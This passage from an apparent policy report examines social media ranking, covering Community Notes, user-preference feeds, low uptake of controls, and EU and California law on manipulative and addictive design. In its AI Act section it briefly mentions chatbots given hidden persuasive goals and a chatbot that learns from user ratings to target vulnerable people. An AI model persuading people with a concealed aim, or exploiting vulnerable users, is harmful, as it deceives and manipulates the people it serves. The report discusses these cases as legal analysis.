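| Post B, a guide to a new voting rule | 90 (60%) | 30 (60%) | 120 | 60% |

Ranking posts by the lower approval rate instead of by likes moves the guide from behind the joke to well ahead of it. Diverse Approval ranked posts this way, but it used a language model's guesses of how an average Democrat and an average Republican would rate each post. The researchers did not systematically check those guesses against real people's ratings, so the weak result is little evidence about how a ranking based on actual approval would perform.

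The best-known system that uses actual approval is Community Notes on X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Nobody has to declare a viewpoint. The software works it out from past ratings, using roughly this formula:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

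If the two posts are treated as notes, the first two terms are zero, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, the joke's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4. These values give 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The guide has a helpfulness of 0.6 and no slant. It scores higher than the joke because the system judges notes by helpfulness after separating out slant. The real model also attributes as much as it can to slant, which further lowers the score of one-sided notes.

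Published notes seem to work. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how posts would have spread without their notes and found that notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies. The reductions were largest when a note appeared soon after the post. Research reviewed in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) also found that readers trust notes more than a bare warning label, whatever their politics.

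*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that people are more likely to delete their posts if the posts receive fact-checking notes, but also that notes prompt angrier replies and can bring a misleading account more likes and followers. It also cites a finding that posts labelled misleading get 37% fewer retweets than posts judged not misleading, though the notes may not have caused the gap because the comparison is between different posts.

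The larger problem is that most notes never appear. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that found 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. The requirement that keeps out partisan notes also blocks many accurate ones on the subjects where people disagree most. Waiting for agreement also takes time, and a false post spreads fastest early on.

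*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the system cannot publish a note unless people from both sides rate it, which may never happen in a small language community. It also asks whether a single scale of viewpoints is enough. If people disagree over two issues, for example economic policy and a war, a note could unite them on one and divide them on the other. The formula cannot settle whether to publish such a note, because that is a choice about which divisions matter.

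None of these studies shows that bridging would make a whole feed less divisive. Community Notes uses bridging to select which corrections to attach to posts, and neither X nor Meta automatically shows a post to fewer people because it has a note.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Another approach is to ask users what they want and rank posts accordingly. Their answers can differ greatly from what their clicks suggest. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts into the feed they would like. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds contained about as many posts from the other political side as the engagement feed, and participants said they wanted varied views. This is more encouraging than the re-ranking by Milli and colleagues,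 which mostly pushed out posts from the other side. But people arranging a feed for researchers may choose what they think they ought to read.

How users are asked what they want from a feed matters a good deal. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview with each user against a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. When people instead filled in a structured form, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% the baseline, which is no clear improvement. Many people apparently need more help working out what they want from a feed than a page of settings provides.

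Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to provide that help while people scrolled. If someone using their browser extension for YouTube Shorts watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, for example, the extension offers to show fewer. It then inserts and removes videos, and imitates the user's viewing so that YouTube's algorithm learns the new preference. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some got these prompts and the rest had to adjust their preferences unprompted.

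People who got the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who didn't. Videos that users said they wanted made up 49% of the feed with prompts and 20% without, and accounted for 59% and 21% of watch time. Fifteen people are too few to estimate the size of these effects reliably, though the difference in how often people refined their preferences is hard to dismiss. The prompts may also shape the preferences they are meant to elicit.

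### Controls that few people use

Some platforms let users replace the ranking altogether. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, anyone can publish a custom feed for others to adopt. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) calls this the first widely used case of outsiders supplying a platform's ranking. Bluesky's web app has no tool for building a feed, so creators have to use other companies' software. Adopting someone else's feed is much easier, but it means a stranger chooses the ranking instead of a company.

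People may not use a control even when it is easy to reach. In the study *PILOT* (2025), ten people tried different ways to shape a feed. When they could describe what they wanted in ordinary language, only four did, while nine still used buttons on individual posts. Some did not want full control. One participant asked for about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without using their instructions, so that they would still come across something new.

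Companies know how many people use their tools, but seldom publish the numbers. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, collected some from US court documents:

| Tool | How it is switched on | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit reminders | By default | 77% to 91% of users |
| TikTok sleep reminders | By the user | 0.7% to 1.8% of users |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | By the user | About 1.5% of users |
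| Instagram "Take a Break" | By the user | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram parental supervision | By parent and child | 0.38% of young US users |
| Instagram "Not Interested" | By tapping it on a post | 0.029% of users |

Most of these figures come from the plaintiffs' filings and expert reports, and the companies say they have not had a full chance to answer them. But the pattern is too strong to be explained by how the figures were selected. Nearly all users keep the default rather than look for a setting to change it. Between 20% and 59% of TikTok users said in company surveys that they wanted more screen-time tools, so low demand does not explain the pattern. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. Before launching "Take a Break", Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it.

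The total benefit of a tool is roughly its effect multiplied by its uptake. The six-second wait in the Danish experiment reduced teenagers' social media use by 36%. If 1.5% of users switched on such a wait, average use would fall by about 0.5%. If 80% of users kept a default that cut their use by 5%, average use would fall by 4%, about seven times as much. TikTok's managers seem to have understood this. According to the court documents, they approved screen-time tools on the condition that time on the app fell by no more than 5%.

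Even people who see a prompt may ignore it. TikTok found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that told them to take a break.

Prompts that slow sharing avoid the problem of uptake because they appear only when someone is about to act. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico published a randomised trial in 2022 in which Twitter users saw a prompt to reconsider posts that software had classified as offensive. They cancelled 9% of the posts and revised 22%, and the group that got prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. The purpose of such prompts is clear and users still make the decision, but most people post what they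 had planned to.

### Whether a calmer feed is benign

The designs that reach the most people are the ones users do not choose, which opens them to the objection of paternalism. A feed quietly tuned to reduce hostility changes how people feel about their political opponents without their consent. If reordering the posts people see is manipulative when it makes them angrier, it is hard to see why it would not be when it makes them calmer.

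The recruitment survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge told people that the researchers were "trying to make a better user experience" and would "make small changes to which content you see", but it did not mention polarisation. On average, participants' experience got slightly worse. Withholding the purpose is normal in an experiment, and an ethics board approved the study. But a company that did the same to its users would be influencing their politics with a hidden aim.

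Paternalism may be the wrong word, because it usually means interfering with people for their own good, and the participants' well-being did not improve. The case for a less hostile feed is mainly that it benefits everybody else, through better tempers and perhaps a healthier democracy. That makes it more like a noise limit than a compulsory seat belt. Noise limits are easier to justify to people who dislike being protected from themselves, but they normally come from a public body that voters can remove.

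Someone also has to decide what counts as hostile. The most successful reordering in the trial demoted moral outrage, which campaigns against real injustice often express. Challenging Stereotypes screened out strongly partisan posts and very pessimistic ones. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such choices raise serious ethical and political questions, and say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. A ranking formula cannot easily separate constructive conflict from destructive conflict, and people who are content with the status quo usually find it easier to stay polite.

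The standard reply is that no feed is neutral. The order of posts affects what people read no matter who chooses it, as Chan and colleagues showed on Reddit. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found strong effects of position even in a Bluesky feed of academic papers that users had chosen to follow. Sorting by date favours whoever posts most often. Competition between feeds does not guarantee even treatment either. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) compared posts with identical text and nearly the same age across 1,366 Bluesky feeds. In 33% of the matched sets, one copy made a feed's top 50 while another did not. Newcomers to a feed lost 74% of their contests with established authors even when they had more followers.

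A platform still steers people if it leaves its present ranking alone, and users did not choose engagement optimisation either. A platform has to pick some order, but, as with nudges, that does not entitle it to pick one for a purpose it conceals.

A platform could avoid concealment by stating that it demotes insults and threats, publishing the list of what it demotes, and marking the posts it has added. Additions are easier to disclose than removals, because a reader can see an inserted news story and ignore it but cannot see a post that the software has removed. Add News is therefore arguably more open than the two rankings that replaced posts, and its effect on polarisation was at least as large. Nobody knows whether disclosure would eliminate these effects. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds about as much when they knew a chatbot's aim, but they were weighing arguments,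 and reordering a feed does not provide any. A trial could test this by telling half the participants what the new ranking was for.

Consent is harder to obtain on a useful scale. The uptake figures suggest that one or two in a hundred users would opt in to a calmer feed, and they would probably not be the angriest. If the calmer feed were the default, most people would keep it without thinking about it. Their consent would be weak, though no weaker than their current consent to engagement ranking. It would be better to describe both feeds to every user and ask them to choose, with neither selected in advance.

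An easy exit matters most when the calmer feed is the default, and it has to work in practice. The European Commission says that very large platforms in the EU must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Facebook and Instagram offered this option, but returned people to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. A Dutch court ordered Meta in October 2025 to make the choice last, and an appeal court upheld the order in March 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that the first court blamed the old design for "choice fatigue", and asks whether people will use the control now that it works. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

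Letting users opt out of a default that limits compulsive use has little downside, because those who opt out mostly bear the consequences themselves. When a default reduces hostility, the users who most enjoy attacks on the other side are the most likely to opt out, and their choice affects other people. A platform that blocked opting out would reduce hostility more, but it could no longer call its ranking a nudge. If the platform states its purpose and keeps users' opt-outs in effect, a calmer default is about as defensible as a betting site's default deposit limit. Otherwise, users have to trust the company to keep using its power over the ranking for ends they would approve of.

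## How laws separate manipulation from lawful persuasion

If a law used a philosopher's definition of manipulation, regulators would have to prove every part of it. Laws therefore rely on facts that are easier to establish, such as a deceptive button, a young user or a serious loss. This makes some cases simpler to prove but leaves out other kinds of manipulation.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulation by AI systems. To prove a breach, an authority has to show four things:

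1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Here the authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique, but must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. Breaching either ban can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

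The authority does not need internal emails proving that someone wanted to distort users' behaviour, because an effect is enough. Guidelines published by the European Commission in February 2025 extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without their developers intending it. This would cover a chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to target vulnerable people, if it did enough harm.

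The Act does not define manipulation (Petrie-Flom Center, 2025). The guidelines explain it largely by contrast with lawful persuasion. A persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but should be open about the aim, give accurate information and leave people able to judge for themselves. Both of the Google DeepMind chatbots with hidden goals would fail to meet this standard, including the one told not to deceive.

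However, most manipulation does too little damage to break the law. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye is using a manipulative technique, but getting some of them to send a few extra messages is not significant harm. Under the guidelines, psychological and financial harm count as well as physical injury, and the harm's severity, duration, scale and cumulative effect are all relevant. Months of guilt trips that cut someone off from friends might therefore qualify, but the authority would have to prove that the app caused the isolation, rather than the isolation leading the person to use the app.

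Betting offers raise the same problem. A single $20 free bet, sent to a customer who has just lost $400, is unlikely to cause significant harm. A year of such offers might, but the authority would have to prove that they caused his losses. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities may not help either. It could protect a customer in severe poverty, but it does not list being tired, upset and eager to win money back as a vulnerability.

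The guidelines come closest to addressing addictive design in their example of a game whose AI studies each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means.

### Deceptive interfaces and systemic risks

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not require proof of serious harm. A regulator can often judge a breach from the screen itself, for example where the button to refuse is hard to find. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a large gap. The ban applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices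 that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the "systemic risks" that their design and ranking create, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These include risks to elections and public debate, so a platform has to consider whether its feed spreads political hostility. Article 34 also covers harm to users' physical and mental well-being, though it does not mention addiction. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) cites recital 83, an explanatory passage in the law, which says that such harm can come from design "that may stimulate behavioural addictions".

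In April 2024 the Commission opened a case under these rules over the addictive effect of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the reward programme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that commitment binding. On February 6, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design had broken the DSA. *Beyond Transparency* describes this as the first time the EU had directly targeted addictive design as a violation in its own right. The Commission named four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a personalised recommender system. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks they create.

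The Commission did not have to prove that TikTok had addicted any particular person. It argued that the company had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long children spent on it at night. It also said users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools too easily. The low uptake figures in US court documents support that criticism. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them.

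Later in 2026 the Commission also issued a preliminary finding on addictive design against Meta, which had denied similar allegations in the United States. In July the EU called for a special mode for young users, according to South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026). The four features the EU listed as addictive were the same as in the TikTok case.

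A preliminary finding is similar to a charge, and the company can see the evidence, reply and offer to change its service before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The company can contest the fine in court.

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, although the smallest companies are exempt. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, describes the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 to explain this duty. The guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that autoplay, push notifications and other features that contribute to excessive use be turned off by default for minors.

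Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harm from design. They blame manipulative and addictive design on business models that depend on engagement, and call for stronger consumer law covering digital services in general.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which predates what the proposal calls the "attention economy". The Act would keep the directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before any of it becomes law.

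Article 10 would ban any interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would cover every business with an online interface. A betting app that hid withdrawals behind six screens would be an obvious target.

The proposal also has a blacklist of ten practices that would always be illegal, so regulators would only have to show that a company used one of them, rather than prove manipulation each time. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without a new law. This would help the list keep up with new designs, but it would also give officials a power that elected legislators have so far kept for themselves.

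Consumer law usually applies to decisions about buying, but the proposal states that continuing to use a service also counts as a "transactional decision". According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, this writes into law an interpretation that had developed under the existing directive. A regulator could therefore act against the design of a free feed that takes up people's time, even though they pay nothing to use it.

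Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for using an app every day) and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc reports that it would apply where a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that effect. The foreseeability test matters because there is generally better evidence that companies foresaw compulsive use than that they wanted it. But for the most part, companies would only have to let people switch these features off.

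The rules on games would be stricter. Under-18s could not buy loot boxes or items that help players win or progress. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to show the odds and let every player turn loot boxes off. Games would also have to show what their virtual currencies cost in real money, and under-18s could use those currencies only with a parent's approval.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but only for large infringements that cross borders. In other cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply twelve months after the law came into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this period short because of the number of interfaces companies would have to redesign.

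The proposal protects vulnerable adults less than early reports suggested. It bans advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive categories of personal data. In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the relevant article does not include one. A betting company could therefore still time free bet offers to individual adults, unless an offer broke one of the more general rules.

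Those general rules do recognise that vulnerability can come from circumstances, and would cover "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A customer who had just lost a month's wages might qualify, but loneliness or tiredness late at night may not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that ordinary exhaustion, loneliness and money worries also change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states.

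### Whether an off switch is enough

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but thinks the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies designed to hold their attention. She compares the off switches to cookie banners, which companies made so irritating that people blamed the privacy rules. The Commission had considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

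She notes that, among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. That is weak evidence of public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the figure leaves out those who opposed action. The evidence on defaults supports her position better. In the Netflix experiment, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day. If 2% of users switched autoplay off and each cut their viewing by that much, average viewing would fall by about 25 seconds a day. If autoplay were off by default and 80% of users left it off, average viewing would fall by about 17 minutes a day.

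However, the Commission's concern about the consumer experience is more than a concession to business, since many people like autoplay. Asking every new user whether they want it would respect both preferences better than a switch in the settings.

Companies could also make the off switch hard to find. Sibony and colleagues list an article that would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules, so regulators could act against a hidden switch. The legal effect of an easy-to-find switch is less clear. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a company could cite one as a defence against a charge of manipulation under Article 10, and wants the text to rule that out.

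Letting users decide also makes less sense for children. Verfassungsblog's *Specifying a Fourth Integrity* (2026), written before the proposal came out, argues that consumer law relies on consent, but a child cannot meaningfully consent to a design that shapes the abilities she would need to consent. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, is meant to deal with children separately. Dreyer's German overview, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, says that news reports focused on the minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account independently. Most of the draft's more than 40 articles concern other matters, including compulsory design rules for social networks, video platforms, games, app stores and chatbots. Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) says the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their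 operative provisions.

### Industry's objections

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In its October 2025 submission, which *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarises, TikTok asked the EU to enforce its current laws before adding new ones. TikTok preferred risk-based rules to blanket bans on features, and defended personalisation as good for consumers and small businesses.

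Esposito and Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive should already prohibit addictive interfaces, either as undue influence or under its general ban on unfair practices. If they are right, the main problem is enforcement. A blacklist would make enforcement easier, because an authority can enforce a ban on a named practice without first winning a long dispute over whether it is unfair. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, the Commission says that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns, so either existing law does not cover many of these designs or few authorities enforce it.

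The games industry has objected most strongly, because many free games make their money from the purchases the proposal would restrict. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) identifies the main dispute as how many games would count as aimed at minors. The rule on virtual currencies would also apply to products "known to be used by minors", which could describe almost any popular game. A broad reading would require studios to check the ages of millions of adults, but many games that children play would be left out under a narrow one.

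The estimated benefits are also open to question. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the law could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. To value that time, the Commission has to decide which hours people would rather have spent on something else, and usage records do not show that.

### California's law on addictive feeds

SB 976, which California passed in 2024, avoids having to define manipulation. It applies to services with "addictive feeds", which choose or order users' posts using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A company may not show such a feed to someone it knows is under 18 without a parent's consent. From January 1, 2027, it must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing one. The state does not have to prove that the feed is addictive or has harmed the child. Children can still search for posts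 and follow accounts, for example in a feed that shows the newest posts first.

In August 2026 a federal court refused to block the law. Companies challenging it argue that choosing which posts to show is speech, as the US Supreme Court accepted for some kinds of curation in 2024. They also argue that children have a right to receive lawful speech, that personalised feeds help them find it, and that a state cannot make this right depend on a parent's permission. The law also affects adults, because companies have to check everyone's age to identify children.

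California replies that the law does not ban any post or favour any opinion, and only stops a company from using a child's data to decide what to show that child next. On this view, software that only predicts what will keep someone watching does not express a message, even if every video it selects does. If a court agrees that the law is neutral about content, the state must meet an easier standard by showing that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

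In an earlier case, in September 2025, the Ninth Circuit suggested that an algorithm is probably speech if it promotes a platform's own message, but probably not if it only reflects users' behaviour. Real feeds do both, since companies demote some content on principle and rank the rest by predicted engagement. The court therefore thought the answer depended on how each company's feed works, and rejected a general challenge by NetChoice, a trade group.

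The same court did block a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from children by default. A like count is information that people read, so the rule restricted speech more directly, and the state had not shown that it needed to go that far. Meta later agreed to hide like counts from under-18s in its settlement with the states, so a settlement can include restrictions that a state may not be able to impose by law.

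Meta's 2020 experiments with chronological feeds offer support to both sides, since users spent less time on the apps, but a larger share of what they saw on Facebook came from untrustworthy sources. The participants were not children, so there is still little direct evidence of how California's rule would affect children.

### Autoplay under each test

Suppose a large video platform open to adults and teenagers plays another video whenever one ends. A recommender system picks the next video based on the user's viewing history. Autoplay is on by default, a countdown shows what is coming, and users can turn autoplay off in the settings.

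| Test | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No, in ordinary use | Only if it exploits their age and is likely to cause significant harm |
| DSA, Article 25 (deceptive interfaces) | Probably not, if the switch is easy to find | Probably not, though the case is stronger |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 (systemic risks) | Yes, but the platform may find other ways to reduce the risk | Yes, on the same terms |
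| DSA, Article 28 (protection of minors) | No | Yes; non-binding guidelines recommend turning it off by default |
| Current EU consumer law | Disputed | Disputed, though the case is stronger |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Yes, but an off switch is largely enough | Yes; the proposed KIDS Act would add design rules |
| California's SB 976 | No | Yes, unless a parent consents |

No law in force clearly requires the platform to turn autoplay off by default for adults. The systemic risk rules come closest, as the TikTok case shows, but they let the platform choose its remedy. For instance, it could keep autoplay and add a break after an hour, if that reduced the risk enough. The Digital Fairness Act would name autoplay but not require it to be off by default, and this platform already lets users turn it off.

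Children get much more protection, and the legal question is simpler. California's SB 976 depends only on the viewer's age and how the company chose the next video. It exempts videos that a child specifically requested, unless they play automatically. The Los Angeles jury's negligence verdict against Meta and YouTube offers another route in the United States, though it concerned the whole design of their platforms and one young woman's injuries.

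Small design changes would alter several answers. If the platform hid the switch, or turned autoplay back on after each update, a regulator would have a much better case under Article 25 of the DSA, even for adults. If the software identified people struggling to stop and picked videos to keep them watching for several more hours a night, the AI Act might apply, provided an authority could prove significant harm.

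Netflix's autoplay would fall outside most of these tests. Starting the next episode hardly requires an AI system, and neither the DSA's platform rules nor SB 976 covers a service that shows its own catalogue instead of users' posts. Yet the clearest experimental evidence that autoplay increases viewing comes from Netflix. Current EU consumer law applies to the company, and the Digital Fairness Act would probably require it to let users turn autoplay off, which they can already do.
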